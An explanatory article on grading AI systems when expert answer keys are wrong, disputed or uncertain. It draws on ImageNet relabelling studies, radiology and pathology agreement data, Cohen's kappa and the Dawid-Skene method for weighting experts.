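# Grading AI systems when experts disagree or are unsure

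## How AI systems are graded, and where the method stops working

The usual way to test how well an AI system does a task is to give it questions that people have already answered and count how often its answers match theirs. In an example from Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, a bank tests a fraud detector by having its analysts mark a batch of transactions as fraudulent or honest, running the detector on the same batch, and comparing the results. Once the analysts have recorded their judgments, they don't have to watch the detector at work. The method becomes unreliable when the people who supply the answers disagree with one another, are unsure, or know less than the system does, because an answer that differs from theirs may be either a mistake or an improvement.

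### Items, answer keys and accuracy

Each question in a test is an item. In image recognition an item is a photograph, and the system has to say what is in it by choosing from a fixed list of categories. The answers that count as correct for the purposes of the test make up the answer key. (Medical papers call it the reference standard; computer scientists call its entries labels.) Accuracy is the share of items on which the system's answer matches the key. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, writes the general case as an average. Each item gets a result r, which is 1 if the system classifies the image correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and for a test of N items

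accuracy = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N

A system that matches the key on 930 of 1,000 photographs therefore has an accuracy of 93%. Burden objects that such averages hide how hard the items were, so two systems can both reach 99% and still differ in what they can do. A more basic problem is that r counts an answer as correct when it matches the key, and the key may be wrong.

The true answer to an item is the correct one, where there is one, whether or not anyone knows it. One photograph in a famous test set shows a sidewinder, a desert snake of North America. For years the key labeled it "Saharan horned viper", a species from another continent that looks almost the same to anyone but a specialist, until *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) corrected the entry. A system that answered "sidewinder" before then got a 0 for that item. Strictly, accuracy measures agreement,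 the share of items on which two sources (here the system and the key) give the same answer, whether or not that answer is right. If 50 of a key's 1,000 entries are wrong, a system that names every photograph correctly scores 95%, while a system that reproduces the key, mistakes included, scores 100%.

For a long time there was little reason to dwell on this, because image recognition was about as easy to grade as a task can be. The photograph of the snake comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures used in a yearly contest. Grading was easy because the contest had a closed list of 1,000 categories and the categories were meant to be easy to tell apart. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers chose the categories so that none contained another. If the list had included both "dog" and "whippet", a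 picture of a whippet would have had two right answers.

The people who supplied the answer key were also close to unanimous, by design. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw a photograph with the definition of a category and voted on whether the object was there. A photograph went into the collection only if a convincing majority said yes. The number of votes needed depended on the category, perhaps five for a Burmese cat and far fewer for a cat. The key was also easy to check, and when Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the test images by hand, they found 5 errors.

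Even here the conditions held only roughly. The same researchers had two people practise on the 1,000 categories and then take the test, with five guesses per image. The person who had practised on 500 images missed the answer in the key 5.1% of the time, compared with 6.8% for that year's winning program on the same images. The other person had practised on 100 images and missed it 12.0% of the time, in about half of those cases because the right category had never come to mind.

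Researchers have since kept finding more errors in the ImageNet key. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) re-examined the validation set, the 50,000 photographs used for most published scores. Five paid raters judged every photograph on which six image models and the original key did not all agree. Unlike the original workers, the raters saw up to eight candidate labels side by side. This mattered because a worker who has to decide only whether a picture shows a "passenger car" may well accept a school bus. Volkov and colleagues later rechecked the whole set with seven annotators they had trained. By their count, about 12% of the original entries are wrong, 33.3% of the photographs have several valid labels, and 3.8% contain nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. That error rate is far higher than 5 in 1,500. The organisers had divided the photographs between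 the test and validation sets at random, so the gap probably comes from how hard people looked and what they counted as an error. The corrections also differ from one another. Earlier relabellings put the share of photographs with several valid labels at between 11.0% and 21.6%, and in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) found photographs that different teams had corrected in different ways. The 2026 count by Volkov and colleagues isn't final either, since their annotators were not wildlife experts and could see model predictions as they worked.

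### Taking the conditions away

An answer key for photographs of cats and school buses needs this much repair, so keys for harder tasks will be worse. Their problems depend on which condition is missing.

Even when the only options are present and absent, radiologists can't be relied on to agree about a faint sign such as a nodule, a small rounded spot on a chest X-ray that can be an early cancer. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* reports agreement among board-certified radiologists on 1,100 chest X-rays, using a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. They scored 0.51 for fractures and 0.18 for nodules. Some readers had not seen the spot, some had seen it but thought it too slight to report, and some had mistaken it for something else. *Interpretation of Thoracic Radiography Shows Large Discrepancies*, a study of emergency patients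 that used a different measure, found the most agreement on pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), at about 0.7, and the least on suspicious nodules, at about 0.4. The two studies rank the other findings differently, but nodules come last in both.

An answer key for these X-rays still needs one entry per image. If the key follows the majority and two of three radiologists saw no nodule, a system that reports one scores 0, even though the third radiologist, who agrees with it, may have been right. There is a true answer, since the nodule is either in the lung or not, but the experts disagree, so the key can't rely on their judgment to supply it.

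Experts can agree completely on a forecast and still leave a grader without an answer key. Suppose five analysts each give a company a 30% chance of defaulting on its debt within two years, and an AI system gives it 55%. The analysts' agreement doesn't supply a correct answer, because their 30% expresses how unsure they are. In two years the grader will know whether the company defaulted, but that one outcome will be weak evidence of which forecast was better. If the company defaults, the system was closer this time, but companies that analysts rightly give a 30% chance of default do default three times in ten. A grader would need many such forecasts and would have to wait for all their outcomes.

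With a legal memo, the method fails at a different point. Suppose a client wants to get out of a lease. One good lawyer bases the advice on a break clause, another on the landlord's failure to repair the roof, and a senior partner might approve either memo. Huyen notes that open-ended tasks in general have too many correct responses for anyone to list them all for comparison. The system's memo won't match any stored memo, good or bad, so it can't be graded against an answer key, and each r has to come from somebody's judgment of quality. A grader can still check some facts, such as whether the cases cited in the memo exist, and lawyers have already embarrassed themselves in court with material that an AI system made up. However, these checks don't establish whether the advice is good, because a memo can give bad advice even when all its citations are correct.

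The thousand-page proof is either valid or invalid, and mathematicians who had read all of it carefully would very likely agree on which, but reading it takes too long. Russakovsky and colleagues found that their human annotators took about a minute per image, so one person could label 1,500 images in about 25 hours. A referee who reads five pages a day needs 200 working days for a single proof, and one bad step on page 700 is enough to invalidate it. Few people are qualified to referee it, since, as Huyen observes, most people can tell when a first-grader's sum is wrong but few can judge doctoral mathematics. An answer key for a hundred such proofs is therefore out of reach unless they are in a form that a program can check.

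Real tasks often lack several of the conditions at once. Two partners might disagree about the lease memo, be unsure how a court would rule, and not have the afternoon they would need to look up the cases.

### Four explanations of an answer that differs from the key

On any task, when a system's answer doesn't match the answer key, the system may be wrong, the key may be wrong, both may be wrong, or the item may have no single right answer. The system's answer is scored 0 for accuracy in all four cases.

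In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed a large image model's apparent mistakes by hand, and their photographs illustrate each explanation for a mismatch. They tested the model on some 20,000 ImageNet photographs, using an earlier team's improved answer key, which accepted several labels where the picture called for them. The model still made 676 apparent mistakes. A panel of five examined them all and debated any on which they were not unanimous.

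In some cases the system was plainly wrong, as when it mistook pieces of dough for a jigsaw puzzle. In others the answer key was wrong. For example, a photograph labeled "bee" showed a bee-fly, which is a kind of fly, and the model had answered "fly". The paper's title refers to a picture of a bagel before baking. The key listed "dough" and the model answered "bagel", and it is hard to see what further fact about the object could make one right and the other a mistake. More often, an item lacks a single right answer because the picture shows several things, such as a computer mouse and a keyboard, and the key has room for only one. Both the system and the key are wrong when a photograph contains nothing from the 1,000 categories, because no category they could choose is correct.

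Of the 676 apparent mistakes, the panel confirmed 378. In the other 298, the model's answer was right or unclear, or the key's entry was faulty. The model's accuracy rose from 96.3% to 97.9%. Vasudevan and colleagues say that about 44% of the apparent mistakes turned out to be correct, which is a little generous to the model because the 298 include the unclear cases. The 221 mismatches in which the model gave an answer that no earlier model had given may be more telling. Nobody had judged those answers before, and in 140 of these cases the panel accepted the answer or threw out the key's entry. But the key's flaws don't excuse the system in general, since about four in ten of the 378 confirmed mistakes were of the jigsaw-puzzle kind, obvious to anyone who knew the categories.

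When the answer key is wrong, the system being graded may be wrong too. Volkov and colleagues looked at how ten models did on the 2,763 photographs that had one valid label but a wrong label in the old key. The best model matched the corrected label only 46% of the time. When a model missed the corrected label, it had either repeated the old key's mistake or made a different one.

Across a whole test, the comparison can still favour the system. Beyer and colleagues graded the original key against their new one as if it were a model, and it scored 90.02%. Two image models scored slightly higher, at 90.55% and 90.54%, although their makers had tuned them to predict the original labels. The margin is small, and one of the two may have had an advantage because it was among the six models whose suggestions determined which labels the raters could consider. The other was not among the six, and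 it also outscored the original key.

The fourth explanation is the easiest to claim without enough evidence. Beyer and colleagues showed raters the remaining mismatches and asked whether each was a "clear mistake", "not a mistake" or "undecidable". Many of the undecidable ones involved breeds and species that an ordinary person can't distinguish. Those photographs have a true answer, which a breeder or a zoologist might know, so the raters' uncertainty reflects the limits of their own knowledge. The unbaked bagel is different, because a professional baker would probably be just as unsure.

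When hard cases were settled, it was usually because someone found more information. The panel of Vasudevan and colleagues accepted "taxi" for an ordinary-looking yellow car after its members recognised a bridge in the background, worked out the city and found pictures of the same model in use as a taxi there. Volkov and colleagues confirmed the sidewinder by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. More votes from people looking at the same image would have helped little in either case. Clues like these are seldom available for a scan, a forecast, a memo or a long proof, so anyone who grades a system on such tasks needs to work out which evidence can separate the four explanations.

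## What expert disagreement can mean, and how it is measured

The experts' disagreements provide some of that evidence, because they have different causes, each with its own remedy. Two radiologists may differ over a chest X-ray because one was tired (a slip), because one is better at the job (a difference in skill), because only one has seen last year's X-ray (missing information), because they draw the line for "nodule" in different places (different thresholds or criteria), or because one minds missing a cancer more than the other does (different values). A second look will probably settle a disagreement caused by a slip, but it won't help when two experts differ only in their values, since they may already agree on every fact.

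### Where disagreements come from

A slip is an answer the expert would take back on another look, as when a reader skips a corner of the image or clicks the wrong box. Researchers can look for slips by showing an expert the same case again after she has forgotten it. If experts contradicted themselves as often as they contradict one another, slips could account for most of their disagreement. But *Idiosyncratic biases in the perception of medical images* reports that radiologists were more consistent with themselves than with each other, which suggests that each has stable habits of perception that colleagues don't share. A changed answer isn't always a slip, because an expert may be unsure about a close case both times and answer it differently.

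Differences in skill are harder to isolate, because a radiologist who reports more pneumonia than her colleagues may be better at spotting it or merely quicker to diagnose it. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2021) separates the two using 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration, where chance largely determined which radiologist read each X-ray. For each radiologist, the paper calculates a diagnosis rate, the share of patients diagnosed with pneumonia, and a miss rate, the share who went home without the diagnosis and came back with pneumonia within ten days. Radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also missed more cases. If all had been equally skilled, they would have missed fewer, so some must have been worse at telling the sick from the healthy. In a model fitted to the data, skill explains 39%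 of the variation in decisions. The method depends on knowing which patients came back.

Experts' disagreement can be traced to missing information when they agree after receiving it. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* (2024), El Sheikh, Mansour and colleagues asked 13 breast pathologists from the UK and Ireland whether ten difficult biopsies showed atypia, meaning cells that look abnormal but don't amount to cancer. The panel split 8 to 5 in favour of atypia on one biopsy, and some members still disagreed after two meetings. A laboratory then stained the tissue for particular proteins. The new sections showed a uniform population of abnormal cells, and the panel agreed that it was atypia.

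The same pathologists also disagreed about criteria. In healthy tissue of this type, the cells line up in a regular orientation. Some panel members took the loss of that orientation as a sign of atypia and others took it as a sign against atypia, so two of them could see the same thing and still give different answers. A shared definition should remove such disagreement, and El Sheikh and colleagues cite an earlier study in which it apparently did. The participants had received written criteria, tutorials and an instruction to classify doubtful cases as "not atypical", and their agreement was excellent. However, that instruction would have raised agreement even if nobody understood the doubtful cases any better.

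Experts can also share a definition but apply it with different thresholds. Eye specialists look for "plus disease", a degree of abnormality in the retinal blood vessels of premature babies that helps them decide whether to treat. Campbell, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues (2016), in *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity*, had eight experts sort images into normal, pre-plus and plus. Ordering the images by severity showed that each expert had their own consistent cut-off. In a companion paper with the same main title, Kalpathy-Cramer, Campbell and colleagues (2016) had six experts also compare images in pairs and say which was worse. On a set of 34 images, their agreement on categories averaged only 0.27, where 0 is chance, but their severity rankings had an average correlation of 0.84. The two numbers aren't on the same scale, but the large gap suggests that the experts judged severity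 similarly and used different cut-offs. For this reason, the program described in *SmartPlus* gives each image a severity score instead of a category.

Values come in when experts have to decide what to do. Chan and colleagues also estimated how much worse each radiologist considered a missed pneumonia than an unnecessary diagnosis. The ratio ran from 5.60 for the radiologist at the 10th percentile to 7.91 for the one at the 90th. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at p and regards a miss as R times as bad as a false alarm. Diagnosing is the better choice when p × R is greater than 1 − p, which works out as

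p > 1 / (1 + R)

The cut-off is about 15% with a ratio of 5.60 and about 11% with a ratio of 7.91. Two radiologists using these different cut-offs would therefore make opposite decisions about a patient even if they agreed that the chance of pneumonia was 13%. A researcher can find such cases by asking each expert for the probability and the decision separately.

In practice, the sources of disagreement mix. A radiologist who is less able to tell which patients are ill has good reason to diagnose more patients as ill, so a difference in skill can produce a difference in thresholds. Discussion helps to identify why experts disagree, since they have to give their reasons. After the two meetings of the breast pathologists, overall agreement rose from 64.1% to 77.2%, although only 9 or 11 of the 13 voted again on each case. Some cases remained contested, including one that split 7 to 6 before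 the meetings and 5 to 4 after them.

### Cohen's kappa

Agreement has an obvious weakness as a measure, which is that two people who answer at random will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In the notation of *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, lightly adapted, it is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If the first reader says yes to a share p₁ of the cases and the second to a share p₂, then p_e = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). This is how often they would agree if each gave the same number of yeses but assigned them to cases at random. Kappa is 1 when agreement is complete, 0 when it equals chance, and negative when it is below chance.

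Suppose two pairs of readers each judge 100 cases. Both pairs agree on 90 of them.

| | Common condition | Rare condition |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 45 | 0 |
| Both say no | 45 | 90 |
| Only the first reader says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second reader says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.8 | −0.05 |

When the condition is common, each reader says yes to half the cases, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 and kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.8. When the condition is rare, each reader says yes to 5 cases in 100. Chance agreement is then 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, and kappa is (0.9 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about −0.05. Chance agreement is higher for the rare condition because readers who say no to nearly every case will agree on nearly all of them, even without looking at the images.

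*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls this combination of high agreement and low kappa the "kappa paradox". The low kappa makes some sense, because the two readers of the rare condition each picked out 5 cases and never picked the same one, so their answers give no sign that they are detecting the same thing. The more serious problem is that a few cases can change kappa a lot. If the readers had picked 3 of the same cases, agreement would have been 96% and kappa about 0.58.

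Statisticians have proposed alternatives to kappa, such as Gwet's AC1, which has the same form but estimates chance agreement differently. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains that this estimate can never exceed 0.5. For the table above, AC1 is 0.80 for the common condition and about 0.89 for the rare one, so the readers who never agreed on a yes score higher than the readers who agreed on 45. Verbal labels don't help much with the choice between measures. Many papers call a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial", following a scale by Landis and Koch, who admitted that their boundaries were arbitrary.

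### Two readers for every mammogram

In the English NHS breast screening programme, two readers judge a woman's mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and decide whether to recall her for further tests. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the two readers agree. The data covered 401,682 women at 22 centres and came from a trial that ran between 2012 and 2014. The researchers included only mammograms that two readers had judged independently, and excluded any for which the second reader reported knowing the first reader's decision. They analysed first screens separately from later ones, when readers can usually compare the new image with an old one.

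The readers agreed on 93.6% of women at first screens and 97.2% at later ones, but kappa was almost the same (0.616 and 0.618) because recalls are rarer at later screens. Each reader wanted to recall about 9% of women at a first screen and under 4% at a later one. Actual disagreement fell from 6.4% to 2.8%, and the disagreement expected by chance fell in almost the same proportion, from 16.7% to 7.2%.

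Prevalence can even reverse a comparison between two groups. At first screens, the readers agreed on 89.8% of the women who turned out to have cancer and 93.6% of the others, as expected, since most healthy breasts are easy to pass. But kappa was higher for the women with cancer, at 0.79 compared with 0.59 for the rest. Each reader recalled nearly six in ten of the women with cancer, so chance agreement in that group was only about 52%, compared with 84% among the others.

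Quinn and colleagues conclude that kappa is unsuitable where a condition is rare or where its prevalence differs between the groups being compared. They prefer percentage agreement, Gwet's coefficient and a version of kappa adjusted for prevalence. Their figures show that kappa can mislead in such comparisons, but percentage agreement also has a weakness, because most of the agreement is on women whom neither reader wanted to recall. Of the women whom at least one reader wanted to recall, both readers chose 48% at first screens and 46% at later ones, going by the study's counts. Readers recalled fewer women at later screens but agreed no better on whom to recall. No single number captures both results, so a study of agreement should report the whole two-by-two table.

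The study also suggests that thresholds explain only part of the disagreement. Pairs of readers who both recalled many women agreed less than pairs who both recalled few. If all readers ranked the women in the same order and differed only in their thresholds, two readers with similarly low thresholds would recall mostly the same women. According to Quinn and colleagues, the readers who recalled many women seem to have differed in which extra women they recalled.

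Every measure also depends on which cases the experts see. The eight eye specialists in Campbell and colleagues' study matched a consensus diagnosis on 80% to 94% of the images in one set but on only 29% to 79% in another. An agreement figure from one set of cases therefore can't be assumed to apply to another without checking how hard the cases are.

### Agreement with doubt, and agreement on a mistake

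None of these measures records how sure the experts are. Experts disagree when they give different answers, and an expert is unsure when she thinks more than one answer could well be right. Either can occur without the other. The five analysts who each gave a company a 30% chance of default agreed but were unsure. Two pathologists with different definitions of atypia can disagree while both are quite certain.

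A yes-or-no vote hides such doubt. In the study by El Sheikh and colleagues, the panel voted 10 to 3 that one biopsy showed atypia. Most members considered it a borderline case that leaned towards atypia, but the vote could not record that. After discussion, nine members voted again, this time 6 to 3 against atypia, so at least three had changed their minds.

Experts can also agree and be wrong. In the Quinn study, 1,279 of the women who had cancer were at their first screen. The two readers split over 131 of them, and in 461 cases neither reader wanted a recall, so in this group a cancer was more than three times as likely to get two votes against recall as a split vote. Those 461 decisions were not necessarily all mistakes, because the count includes cancers that doctors found up to the next scheduled screen, and some may not have been visible yet. But an answer key built by accepting every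 unanimous decision would record all 461 women as healthy.

### A cell between two types

*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses a harder case, classifying bone marrow cells to diagnose multiple myeloma. This is a cancer of plasma cells, a kind of white blood cell. To diagnose it, a specialist spreads bone marrow on a slide and counts the plasma cells. According to Gitau, the World Health Organization's 2022 criteria require at least 10% of the cells to be plasma cells descended from a single abnormal one. But plasma cells range continuously from normal to highly abnormal, and experienced specialists can disagree on whether a borderline cell counts.

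A few such cells can decide the diagnosis. Suppose 48 of the 500 cells on a slide are clearly plasma cells of the relevant kind and 4 are borderline. A specialist who leaves out the borderline cells gets 9.6%, and one who includes them gets 10.4%. Gitau's paper is conceptual and has no agreement data, but a study of a different group of bone marrow diseases illustrates the problem. In *WHO/ICC Classification for Myelodysplastic Neoplasms/Syndromes Performs Better for Subtype Cytomorphological Diagnosis?*, observers estimated the percentage of immature cells in bone marrow and agreed only moderately (0.68, where 1 is perfect). When their estimates were sorted into ranges, agreement was best below 5% and worst between 5% and 9%.

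Gitau argues that when two specialists disagree about a borderline cell, neither is simply wrong, because they are applying slightly different versions of a professional standard that nobody has fully written down. An AI system that learned from one specialist would pick up that specialist's version, and a majority vote would hide that the cell was borderline. If a system gives a cell a 52% chance of being a plasma cell and a 48% chance of being a precursor of another type, reporting only "plasma cell" hides the nearly even odds, which are what the doctor most needs to know.

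In that last example, the specialists may just lack information. A plasma cell and a precursor cell are different kinds of cell, and a further test might tell them apart, as staining did for the breast biopsy. If it can, one of the two labels is correct. Gitau's argument is strongest for a cell at an intermediate stage, because even someone who knew everything about it would still have to decide what to call it.

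### Does disagreement mean that there is no right answer?

Expert disagreement about an item does not by itself show that the item has no right answer. That conclusion also requires the assumption that competent experts would agree on the right answer if there were one.

The first premise is often less certain than a split vote suggests. One expert may have made a mistake that she would correct on a second reading. The experts may also be answering different questions. The two radiologists who both put the chance of pneumonia at 13% disagree only about treatment, and pathologists who define atypia differently can contradict each other while agreeing about every cell on the slide. A grader has to specify the question and its definitions before a split vote can count as disagreement about the item.

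The second premise is false as stated, because competent experts differ in skill and what they know. When two readers disagree about the mammogram of a woman who has a tumour, there is a true answer, as there was for the lung nodule, and one reader was closer to it.

A question can still have a true answer when people construct its answer key, and it is a related mistake to infer otherwise. *Position* (2026), which argues that every answer key is a human construction, gives the example of a mushroom data set whose labels come from a field guide. The poisonous class includes mushrooms of unknown edibility, so a system that learns those labels has learned a cautious convention. But each of those mushrooms is either safe to eat or not, regardless of its label.

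A more careful version of the second premise can be true. If experts still disagree after they have every relevant fact, use the same definition and have had time to reconsider, the definition probably doesn't settle the case. The intermediate bone marrow cell is such a case, and some of the breast biopsies may be too. In all ten patients, the later, larger biopsy was benign and the first yearly mammogram afterwards was normal, so their outcomes could not show which pathologists had been right about atypia.

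Even then, the conclusion covers only the borderline items. The same 13 pathologists were unanimous on two of the ten biopsies, one with atypia and one without, so the category has clear cases. In *Multi-Stage Fine-Tuning of Pathology Foundation Models with Head-Diverse Ensembling* (2026), experts reviewed 1,789 white blood cells on which a model and the existing label differed. They judged 10.6% ambiguous and thought either the label or the model was wrong on the rest. Most answers to an ambiguous item are still wrong. A system shouldn't lose a point for calling the intermediate cell a plasma cell or a precursor, but it should for calling it a red blood cell.

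## Making an answer key from experts who disagree

Testing an AI system on chest X-rays or photographs of moles requires turning experts' conflicting answers into an answer key. The simplest methods keep one answer per item, while more elaborate ones keep more of what the experts said. Each method relies on an assumption about how experts make mistakes, and the key becomes unreliable where that assumption is false.

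### A single expert or a vote

The cheapest answer key comes from one expert. Every answer she gives counts as correct, so a system earns points for copying her mistakes and her cut-off for borderline cases. According to *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, developers of AI for chest X-rays often checked their programs against a majority vote or even a single reader.

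A majority vote assumes that each expert is right more often than not and that experts err independently of one another. When both assumptions hold, voting helps a good deal. If three experts are each right on 80% of items, at least two of them are right on 89.6%:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

With five such experts the figure rises to 94.2%. But on items that most experts get wrong, a majority vote is less accurate than a single expert. If a cracked rib is so faint that each radiologist has only a 40% chance of noticing it, a majority of three will find it 35.2% of the time.

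For findings that people tend to overlook, a key can instead record a fracture whenever at least one reader reports it. With the same three readers, the faint fracture then ends up in the key 78.4% of the time. But this rule also produces more false alarms. If each reader wrongly reports a fracture on 5% of healthy X-rays, the key will show a false fracture for about 14% of them, compared with 0.7% under majority vote.

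Both rules also discard information. The key is the same whether the vote was 3 to 0 or 2 to 1, and two weak readers can outvote a strong one.

### Discussion among the experts

Adjudication lets the experts exchange reasons before the key is final, on the assumption that those with better reasons will persuade the others. Duggan and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Improving reference standards*, the study of 1,100 chest X-rays in which single radiologists agreed poorly on nodules. The images came from five hospitals in India. Since most X-rays show nothing of interest, the researchers deliberately included about 500 that were probably abnormal.

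Nine radiologists worked in two separate groups. For each image, three from each group formed a panel, and each member first answered alone. Each panel then discussed its own disagreements in writing, on a website that hid the readers' names so that nobody could defer to a senior colleague. In each round, every reader gave an answer and left comments for the others. After two rounds, a majority vote settled any remaining disagreements.

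The researchers had no CT scans to show which answers were right, so they measured how well the two panels agreed with each other. As before, 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

| Finding | Two single readers | Two panels, majority vote | Two panels, any reader | Two panels, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity (a cloudy area of lung) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
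| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Voting improved agreement for every finding. Discussion then added a lot for fractures and edema and little or nothing for the rest.

The panels resolved 88% of their disagreements within two rounds of discussion, but this is weak evidence that they found the right answers, because people who keep discussing a question will usually come to agree whether or not they are right. Agreement between two panels that never spoke to each other is better evidence. If discussion merely let the more stubborn reader win, there would be little reason to expect both panels to reach the same answer.

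For fractures, the evidence suggests that discussion moved readers towards the truth. When they had split over a fracture, they nearly always ended by marking it present, because a reader who had missed a cracked rib could see it once a colleague pointed it out. Similarly, two of three readers had called the heart in one image normal, but the third measured its width against the width of the chest and persuaded them. In both cases, the dissenter could point to evidence that the others could check.

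Other findings are less encouraging. Readers settled most disputes about edema by marking it "absent", so agreement may have risen partly because both panels dismissed doubtful cases. Agreement on nodules fell because one panel increasingly chose a "hedge" option, which the analysis counted as present. On one image, readers within each panel disagreed about whether there was a pneumothorax. After discussion, the two panels reached opposite conclusions, so discussion led one of them to the wrong answer.

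The panels still applied different thresholds after discussion. For every finding except fractures, the second panel marked between 25 and 66 more images as positive than the first did. A system graded against the second panel's key would therefore have more findings to detect. Neither panel discussed the images on which its three readers had initially agreed, so any mistake that all three made entered the key uncorrected.

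For fractures, the any-reader rule did as well as discussion (0.75 compared with 0.74) and took much less of the radiologists' time. Duggan and colleagues recommend the any-reader rule for findings that readers overlook. For findings that depend on a threshold, they recommend writing down the threshold before the panel seeks consensus.

### Estimating how reliable each expert is

A vote would be fairer if better experts counted for more. But nobody can tell who is better without knowing the true answers, which the vote is supposed to supply. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of observer error-rates using the EM algorithm*, proposed estimating the true answers and each expert's error rate together.

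1. Guess the true answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and calculate how often each expert errs and how common each answer is.
3. Use those figures to recalculate the probability of each possible answer to each item, so that experts with fewer errors carry more weight.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new probabilities, and repeat until the figures stop changing.

For a yes-or-no question, the calculation in step 3 is

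P(yes) = sY / (sY + (1 − s)N)

Here s is the estimated share of items whose true answer is yes. Y is the chance that the experts would give the answers they gave if the true answer were yes, and N is the same chance if the true answer were no. The algorithm gets Y and N by multiplying the experts' individual chances.

Suppose three radiologists, A, B and C, look for a nodule on eight X-rays. The full algorithm uses two error rates for each expert, one for X-rays with a nodule and one for X-rays without, but one rate per expert is enough to show how it works.

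| X-ray | A | B | C | Majority | P(yes) after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 97% |
| 2 | no | no | no | no | 3% |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no | 58% |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes | 80% |
| 5 | no | yes | no | no | 20% |
| 6 | yes | yes | no | yes | 93% |
| 7 | no | no | yes | no | 7% |
| 8 | yes | yes | no | yes | 93% |

A differs from the majority on one in eight X-rays, B on two in eight and C on three in eight, so their estimated error rates are 12.5%, 25% and 37.5%. The majority says yes to half of the X-rays, so s is 0.5.

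On X-ray 3, A said yes and the others said no. If there is a nodule, A was right and the others were wrong, and the chance of that is 0.875 × 0.25 × 0.375, or about 0.082. If there isn't, A was wrong and the others were right, and the chance of that is 0.125 × 0.75 × 0.625, or about 0.059. The probability of a nodule is then 0.082 / (0.082 + 0.059), or about 58%, which favors A's answer even though the other two experts disagreed.

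In the next round, the algorithm recalculates the error rates from the probabilities in the last column. C's rate rises to 48%, about as bad as tossing a coin, and the probability of a nodule on X-ray 3 goes up to 77%. Eight X-rays are far too few to justify rating C so poorly, so a real application needs many more answers from each expert.

The algorithm never uses a true answer. It counts an expert as reliable when other experts agree with her, which is sensible only if experts who are wrong tend to be wrong on different items. Multiplying the chances in step 3 is correct only if the experts err independently once the true answer is fixed. If two experts are each right 80% of the time and both say yes, the formula gives a 94% probability of yes (assuming yes and no are equally likely beforehand). But if the second expert always gives the same answer as the first, her vote adds no information,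 and the probability is still 80%.

Shared errors can therefore make the algorithm rate the most accurate expert as the least accurate. Suppose there are 100 X-rays, and B and C, who trained together, always give the same answers and are wrong on 20. A's errors are independent of theirs, and A is wrong on 10. B and C form the majority every time, so the algorithm starts by giving them an error rate of zero. A should differ from them on 26 X-rays: 18 where only they are wrong and 8 where only A is wrong. The algorithm therefore gives A an error rate of 26%, and repeating the steps changes nothing. It assigns complete confidence to every answer in its key, but the key is right on only 80 X-rays, while A's answers alone would have been right on 90.

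Real experts do share errors, if less perfectly. In the mammogram study by Quinn and colleagues, both readers cleared 461 women who had cancer at first screens. If the readers had erred independently, the number would have been about 217. This can happen without any shared bad habit, since some tumours are hard for everyone to see. But the algorithm can't distinguish a tumour that every reader misses from a healthy breast, because all the readers vote "no cancer" in both cases.

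*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to score AI systems. Human judges grade answers from several systems as wrong, partly right or right, and the paper estimates each judge's error rates much as Dawid and Skene did. It then awards partial credit based on the probability of each grade, whereas the usual method would give each answer its most probable grade. Suppose a partly right answer is worth half a point, and one answer has an estimated 10% chance of being wrong, 30% of being partly right and 60% of being right. That answer earns 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.75 points, while the usual method would award 1.

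Bonagiri and colleagues wanted rankings of systems that stay the same when some judges drop out, so they repeatedly removed judges at random and ranked the systems again. Partial credit showed its clearest advantage on a set of 960 answers by six language models, where 65 judges had been unanimous on only 16.6% of the answers. It gave the most stable ranking there, and majority vote gave the least stable. On two other data sets every method was perfectly stable, but each of those sets compared only two systems, which leaves little room for a ranking to change. On a small set of medical summaries, partial credit was slightly less stable than the alternatives.

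A stable ranking can still be wrong. In simulations where the researchers knew the true answers, the ordinary Dawid-Skene method came closer to those answers than partial credit did. Bonagiri and colleagues also still assume that errors are independent, which they list as a limitation of their method. If all the judges prefer long answers, for example, removing a few judges will hardly change the ranking.

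### Keeping the whole spread of opinions

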